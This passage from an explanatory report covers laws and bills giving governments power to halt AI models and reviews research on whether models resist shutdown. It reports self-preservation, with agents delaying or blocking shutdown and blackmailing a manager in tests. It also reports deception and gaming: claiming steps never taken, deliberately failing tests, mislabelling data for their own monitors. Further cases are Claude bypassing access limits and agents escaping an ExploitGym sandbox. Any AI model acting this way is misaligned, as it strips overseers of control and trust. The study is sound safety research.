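The supporters listed in Lieu's press release are advocacy groups, including ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and none are AI developers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argued that companies able to monitor and shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said that addressing the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI would take more work.

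Lieu also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As he describes it, the question was about companies having an off switch, so the result is weaker evidence that voters support letting the government order its use.

Charles (2026) claimed in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident, act proportionately and defend the order in court. But the complaint has some force, because the loss-of-control definition is so broad that a determined official could probably find an incident at any large developer.

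The Trump administration may also dislike the idea. POLITICO noted that, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters had reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. Other governments had become wary of Washington's control over the models they use, and a law with this name would make it harder to reassure them.

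The Senate has considered a separate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican, asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Paul warned that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. His objection prevented quick passage of Kennedy's bill but did not directly affect the House bill. He could object to that one too if it reached the Senate with little time left.

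By 19 October the House bill had 12 cosponsors, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida were the only Republicans. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, which would give both chambers about a month to act. If they do not pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

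Its prospects in the House should then improve, because Democrats will have a majority and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post there. Saxena (2026) reported in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu is also preparing a separate bill on testing and disclosure. At an event on 1 December, he said that Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements may need revision as the technology changes. A reintroduced Kill Switch Act could apply that principle to the definition of an incident, which CISA cannot currently revise.

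## How do other proposals and foreign laws assign the power to halt?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a halt only after an incident had occurred. Other proposals would let them act earlier, by blocking a model's release or stopping a company from training it. A company can obey a ban on a future training run simply by not starting it, and no model exists yet that could interfere. An emergency order to stop a running model, however, works only if the model and the software around it respond to the company's commands.

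### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. Most of the bill concerns safety reports and outside assessments, like California's SB 53. But section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this power expressly covers training and models that a company keeps to itself.

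The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

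The bill does not require harm to have happened, and it may not require harm to be close. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, so a model that might cause a disaster in two years arguably poses a present risk. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, but the Secretary could reasonably argue for acting on test results alone, which the AI Kill Switch Act rules out.

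The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts particular users or uses, or that lets a model run only with specified safeguards. In June 2026, such an order could have required Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report instead of cutting off every foreigner.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger were urgent. The company could request a hearing within ten days, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the department would have 14 days to answer a company that applied for release.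 The AI Kill Switch Act has no such rules for restarting a model.

Court review is weaker. No judge could suspend a provisional order unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days on a preliminary view of the evidence. The public lost access to Fable 5 for less than half that time. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but would have to obey it unless the court suspended it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

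Section 8 would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI had called for legislation to replace the use of legally questionable powers "with no due process for the affected company" when it commented on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte had negotiated with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. But section 8 would not fully prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a later Commerce Secretary could claim that an export restriction rested on that ground alone. If Congress passed both bills, the clause that makes section 8 exclusive could also block some orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it overrides any law that does not expressly refer to section 8.

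The bill's largest gap is that it does not expressly require developers to build a way to shut a model down. The Commerce Department might be able to fill this gap by rule, because it would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover how they respond to serious incidents. SB 1047 had the opposite weakness, since it required developers to be able to shut a model down but gave no official the authority to order them to do so.

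The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is also a problem because most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, and the department could raise it but not lower it.

An order would cover modified versions of the named model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them defy it. A cloud company that kept hosting the model for the developer would probably be bound, but an unrelated person running a stolen copy would not.

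The Secretary would learn of dangers partly from developers, who would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, including a loss of control. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours.

### Amodei's proposal to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have a power that does not depend on an emergency. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". It builds on his June proposal, which called for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research as well as cyberattacks and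 biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models under the new powers, and the government could block internal training runs as well as releases. An agency would also set capability thresholds and hold back any model that reached one without adequate safeguards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh calls the combination "close to a license to train" because the agency could act even without imminent danger.

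Under Amodei's suggested speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and the concern is that this loop could accelerate until people can no longer follow it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for now. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January to work on safeguards.

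One advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody has to prove a model dangerous first, because the wait begins when training ends. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier enough to be covered, and check that staff don't use them early. This is difficult to do from outside the company, so the proposal depends heavily on the evaluators inside.

The delay might also be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. These figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but the reasoning holds as long as successive models are close in ability. The wait may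 be more useful as time to test a model before it helps build its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and argued that the only safe course is to stop the car. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

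*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI's essay proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. But Parekh notes that the essay gave the government no role in enforcing those limits, so the proposal would add nothing to its power to halt a model.

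### Testing without a power to halt

OpenAI had offered a more detailed plan for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes three parts. Congress would adopt the substance of state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and then override the states. It would strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI was improving itself. The government would also prepare for attacks on computing, biological and digital systems. The paper's summary of the plan does not mention CAISI having the power to order a halt.

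U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed stricter testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data or weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

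The bill's ban on release is limited. A company would have to participate, but its model would not have to meet any standard. The department would send the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model anyway. The ban would not stop training or internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. The bill also contains no procedure for ordering a running model to stop.

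S. 2938 is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would also prepare options, including "potential nationalization", for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law before officials could use most of those options.

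### The EU's two separate powers

The EU AI Act's stop-button rule applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. A frontier model does not count as high-risk simply because it is powerful. If a company builds a hiring system on a frontier model, that system needs a stop function, but the model itself may not have one.

A company using a high-risk system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can require corrections or a recall when a system breaks the rules, but they may give the operator up to 15 working days to act. Perez points out that the legal duties can also fall on the wrong party. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system usually takes over those duties, even though the original company may still be running the system.

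The European Commission has a separate power to restrict the availability of general-purpose models, withdraw them from the market or recall them. A company that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power applies only to the market, so a company could withdraw a model from sale and continue to train it or use it internally.

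As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled both the high-risk rules and the Commission's enforcement powers to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. Under that proposal, the Commission's power over general-purpose models would take effect well before the stop-button rule.

European rules partly address AI systems that resist shutdown. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models identifies the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". However, a recital creates no duty of its own, and the code lets the developer decide whether a risk is acceptable and whether to withdraw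 the model.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because the trigger is danger, an official would not have to prove a violation first.

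But the minister responsible for technology can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a company to activate a function it was never required to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated staff or procedure, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to end a violation, and the law funds research into how to implement emergency shutdown.

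Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national AI law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also demand a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chatbots have also had to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

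### Perez's count of forty instruments

These foreign laws account for most of the binding provisions that Perez found. All forty instruments in his survey are mainly intended to govern AI. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a type of output, such as deepfakes. He counted an instrument if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required a system to be built so that someone could stop it.

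Seven of the forty met that test: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for action against a service or someone's right to use it. Counting California's law is generous, because it deals with labels on AI-generated content. It requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

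The list is more informative than the proportion, seven in forty. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately although they address the same problem. Counting them as one entry would change the proportion to seven in 28. Several other entries are voluntary standards or company policies, which could not contain a binding legal requirement. He also counted only enacted laws, and his separate discussion of American proposals omits the FRONTIER Act. Still, the survey supports his main conclusion that few governments can order a running AI system to stop.

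Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that commit them to delaying development or withholding a release in some circumstances, but Perez found no provision in these policies for stopping a model already in service. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

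### Acting before or after a model runs

The main powers differ most in how early officials can use them and whether they cover models that a company has not released.

| Law or proposal | Who may order a halt | Trigger | Training and internal use | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Both | Department hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | Training not listed; internal use unclear | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
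| Amodei's proposal | A government agency | Capability without matching safeguards | Both | An administrative process, still to be defined |
| S. 2938 | Nobody; the ban on release is automatic | Refusal to join the testing programme | Neither | None specified |
| EU power over general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary | Neither | EU courts |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Not specified | Recipient may refuse for good cause |

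If a law requires approval in advance, the developer cannot train or release a model until officials have finished their tests and resolved any doubts. Under an emergency power, the model keeps running until someone notices a danger, an official decides to act, and the company carries out the order. Delay at any of these steps gives a model that resists control more time to interfere.

Approval in advance also has problems. An agency can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to decide whether to block a training run based on the planned computing or the abilities of earlier models. Once training starts, the model is already running some of the time, because reinforcement learning requires it to act and developers test unfinished versions. OpenAI was doing such testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

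Tests before release can also miss dangers, as they did with Fable 5's safeguards, and a model might behave well only in tests. Because test results may depend on the model's cooperation, approval in advance does not entirely remove the need for it.

A government would need both the power to intervene at any stage and the power to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary the first power, but companies could train and release models freely until an official found a danger. Amodei's thresholds would provide the second, which would require an agency with enough expertise to judge the safeguards and enough independence to reject inadequate ones.

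## Do AI models resist being shut down?

Theorists have long had reason to doubt that an AI model will always stop when its developer tells it to, because a system is less able to achieve almost any goal once it is switched off. Since 2025, some models have obstructed shutdown in experiments, often when it would have interrupted a task. The leading American models tested in 2026 nearly always stop if the instruction is clear and they can check who sent it, but they are less reliable when they cannot check the sender.

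### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose an agent is repairing a company's software. It scores 100 points if it finishes the repair and nothing if it doesn't. Partway through, the operator tells it to stop. If it complies, it scores 0. If it resists, it loses 5 points for the effort but has a 50 percent chance of finishing, so its expected score is 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore resist.

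Staying on is useful to the agent only because the repair requires it, and nothing in this calculation represents a fear of death. The same would hold if the job were translating a novel or booking flights. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) applies the idea to current agents and attributes their self-preserving behaviour to the pursuit of goals, combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

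A fixed penalty for resisting deters the agent only when the reward is small enough. If the agent loses another 50 points for resisting, its expected score falls to −5 and it no longer resists. But the same penalty is too small when the repair is worth 200 points, because resisting yields 0.5 × 200 − 5 − 50 = 45. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of points can't express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", since the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer has to rank the command above every other objective instead.

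Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being stopped by awarding it the full 100 points whenever that happens. Accepting the stop then scores 100, while resisting scores 95, because the agent gets 100 points either way and loses 5 on the attempt. But if the compensation were too high, say 120 points, the agent would gain by provoking its operator into stopping it. Even with the right compensation, the agent would have no reason to repair a broken stop button.

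"Corrigibility", as Nate Soares and his colleagues described it in 2015, requires more than indifference to being shut down. Thorstad lists their conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Soares and his colleagues also worried that an agent that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson reply that this danger is less serious than it looks, and they recommend building such agents.

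"The Off-Switch Game," a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, examines how uncertainty about the goal affects an agent's incentive to allow shutdown. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the repair is worth 100 points to the operator and a 40 percent chance that it would do 50 points of damage. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If the agent leaves the switch alone, and the operator stops it only when the repair would do damage, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Allowing the stop is better by the agent's own standard because the operator knows whether the repair would do damage and the agent does not.

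This depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, the value of leaving the switch alone falls to 40 and the advantage is gone. An agent that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from being stopped. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result that such an agent has an incentive to disable its switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The worst case is therefore a confident model that considers its operator mistaken, and some emergencies would involve one.

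Elliott Thornley's "shutdown problem" is a stricter version: design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when left running to what it expects when shut down. According to Perez, Thornley's theorems also show that some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive.

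One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model might prefer to finish its task until someone tells it to stop, if its training has made the request itself a reason to stop. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so showing that survival helps with one of them isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Only tests can show whether trained models act on the incentive the theory describes.

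### How recent models respond to a stop request

The most direct test so far is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers cut off recordings of agents doing software work at ten different points, inserted a request to shut down, and recorded what the model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and sessions with six wordings of the request, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

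Most models stopped nearly every time. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of tests on any of the three task sets. The open-weight models failed more often, with the highest rate, 11.7 percent, coming from Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The signature check mattered a great deal. In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text that the models could not verify. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response to these was to continue the task.

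| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

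The first two columns of figures are for Terminal-Bench 2. On that benchmark, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unverified requests but was very hard to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all requests, including most of the fake ones. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about forged instructions. Developers encourage this caution because attackers use such instructions. Perez recounts a case outside such tests in which an agent made the opposite mistake, shutting itself down and handing over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

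Caution doesn't explain every failure to stop. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. Another request included a warning that the task's budget was nearly spent, and the same model took this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. Wording also mattered in the developers' sessions, where models ignored 2.7 percent of direct requests to stop but only 0.3 percent of messages saying the task had been cancelled.

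Even a low rate could matter at scale. If a developer had to stop 100,000 agents at once and 0.3 percent carried on, 300 would still be working. But Biyani and colleagues measured only the response to one request, and a real operator could repeat it or cut off the server. Their test would also score a model as fully compliant if it prevented the request from being sent, for example by persuading its operator never to ask for a shutdown.

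### Leaving the decision to the model

The rates are much higher when a person asks the model to decide whether it will be shut down. Zhang and colleagues published a test of this in November 2026, covering 15 models and 142 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds faults in its own dose checks, and filing the safety report will get it deactivated. A simulated person describes the problem, leaves the decision to the agent and then says nothing more. Two other AI models judged the agent's behaviour, and a rule-based check of its action record determined whether it had taken the necessary step.

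Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26 percent of the runs, and in 70 percent of those runs the outcome didn't happen. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 was also among the lowest. The rate was 61 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company as Opus, and 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored only about 1 percent of verified stop requests in the October test. Most of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues wrote their basic scenarios to push the agent towards self-preservation, for example by making the consequence permanent deletion and telling the agent that nobody would review what it did. They also counted milder behaviour, such as handing the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43 percent of its cases. The researchers classed this as delay,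 although they accept that it can be reasonable. The results are weak evidence of how often a model would defy an explicit order, but they suggest that a developer should not let a model decide whether it needs to be shut down.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour was more worrying than Claude Haiku 5.5's, though their totals were similar. Gemini acted covertly in 55 percent of its cases, for example by filing an incomplete report, and interfered directly with the process in 46 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did neither. When they objected, they either said so openly or stalled, and usually cited the interests of other people.

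Agents' statements often didn't match their actions. In 35 percent of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9 percent, it claimed to have finished a step that it hadn't taken. Someone reading only the conversation would have concluded that the agent had complied. Concealment of this kind is one of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act, and investigators would probably need records of the agent's actions to prove it.

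### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

The best-known experiment used older models. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Perez, they ran more than 100,000 trials.

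Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. That result on its own is not very surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt their work.

Resistance varied sharply with the instructions. A line in the user's message telling the model to allow a shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they said that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

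Perez also notes that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt. This was unexpected because developers use the system prompt, a standing instruction that ranks above anything the user types, for rules they want a model to follow. Perez concludes that even a firmly worded instruction is only one more influence on what the model does.

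Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had mostly been confused. The same user had told them to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. In their version of the experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly which instruction took priority and explained that the model should keep asking for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It didn't return when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped.

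This is good evidence that ambiguous instructions caused much of the original effect. Thorstad gives other reasons to be cautious about the result. The experiment used only one kind of task, in which resisting shutdown did no serious harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained once the instructions were clear.

The explanation is only partly reassuring, though, for someone who has to halt a model in an emergency. Rajamanoharan and Nanda knew exactly which conflict to resolve and could adjust their wording until it worked. A developer can't foresee every conflict between a request to stop and the tasks its customers have set. In the October 2026 results, newer models handle the conflict much better, but some models still put the task first after confirming that the request is genuine.

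### Workarounds in Anthropic's own use

Laboratory scenarios are artificial, so it helps to look at what models have done when nobody was testing their response to shutdown. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. In two of them, Claude got around a restriction, by reaching data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee and by bypassing limits on its own browsing tool. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

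*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Nobody had ordered Claude to shut down in these cases, so they are not examples of shutdown resistance. They resemble it in one way, which is that Claude treated a barrier that should have ended that line of work as an obstacle to get past.

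A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents that arose from cybersecurity exercises. It found that Claude's actions were misaligned but narrow. The models did nothing beyond trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. They made no attempt to hide the evidence, which a model that wanted above all to protect itself would have had reason to do. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on attacking. This behaviour looks more like excessive persistence with an assigned job than self-protection, and the agents in the July 2026 breach also seem to have been preoccupied with the program that scored their test.

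### Finishing a task and wanting to survive

A model might obstruct a shutdown to finish a job, as the repair agent did in the example above, or because it has a lasting aim to survive. A model with that aim would resist even when it had no work to finish, and would carry the aim from one job to the next. Most of the evidence suggests that models resist in order to finish a job. Schlatter and his co-authors named incomplete tasks as the cause in their paper's title, and the clearer instructions in DeepMind's version would have done little to stop a model that valued survival above obedience.

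Zhang and colleagues found that the task only partly explained how agents behaved. They built pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear the consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 percent when the score changed nothing. They also mislabelled training data more often when it would be used to build a monitor for themselves (21 percent) than when the monitor was for another agent or a human employee (7 percent).

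Other paired comparisons gave the opposite result. When researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a cost-cutting exercise, agents broke the rules to save an ordinary software tool at least as often as to save themselves.

The share of runs in which the agent blocked the outcome also fell, from 24 to 12 percent, when it faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. It cited its own fate in 3 percent of runs, down from 10 percent, but still cited the task in 12 percent. This suggests two sources of resistance that need different remedies. A developer could reduce resistance tied to the agent's fate by keeping the weights and saying so, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to do after an order, and resistance tied to the task by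 making sure that someone else can finish the work.

Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) described University of California research on this "peer preservation", which became more common when a model knew others were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested a "general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", possibly learned from human writing. Such an aversion could interfere with a shutdown even if the model had no interest in its own survival, for instance if a developer used one agent to switch off another.

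The most dramatic evidence for a wish to survive comes from Anthropic's tests in 2025. The company put each model in a fictional firm where emails revealed that a manager planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Leading models from several companies blackmailed the manager in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to Perez. But the scenario was contrived, and Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 percent of samples) than when it called the situation a test (6.5 percent).

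Anthropic has since blamed the behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the models were partly imitating a familiar story, which makes it less likely that they had a lasting aim to survive. But a model imitating a machine that resists shutdown could still do real damage if it had the tools.

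*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. None of the studies provided strong evidence for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory. The reviewers add that such evidence may be unobtainable for the most dangerous behaviours, because no responsible researcher would create the conditions needed to collect it.

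Current evidence suggests that some models prioritize an assigned task over an instruction to stop, and that some also respond to threats against themselves within a particular scenario. No experiment has shown a lasting aim to survive, but the experiments are poorly suited to finding one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals supplied in the conversation, and that a model with misaligned goals acquired in training might resist more. Such a model would also have a reason to comply whenever it suspected a test, because its developer might retrain it if it failed. Clear priorities and a verifiable stop signal should counter most of the resistance observed so far, but neither would help much against such a model.

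## At which steps could an order fail against a model that resists?

A government order to stop a model depends on seven steps. Someone has to detect that something is wrong, trace it to a particular model and its owner, and decide that a stop is justified. An official then issues the order, the company carries it out, and somebody has to verify that the model has stopped and make sure it stays stopped. The June 2026 order against Anthropic tested only the middle steps, since officials already knew which models they wanted offline and whom to call. The July 2026 breach is a better guide to the other steps, although no official issued an order and OpenAI had to find and stop its own agents.

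### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

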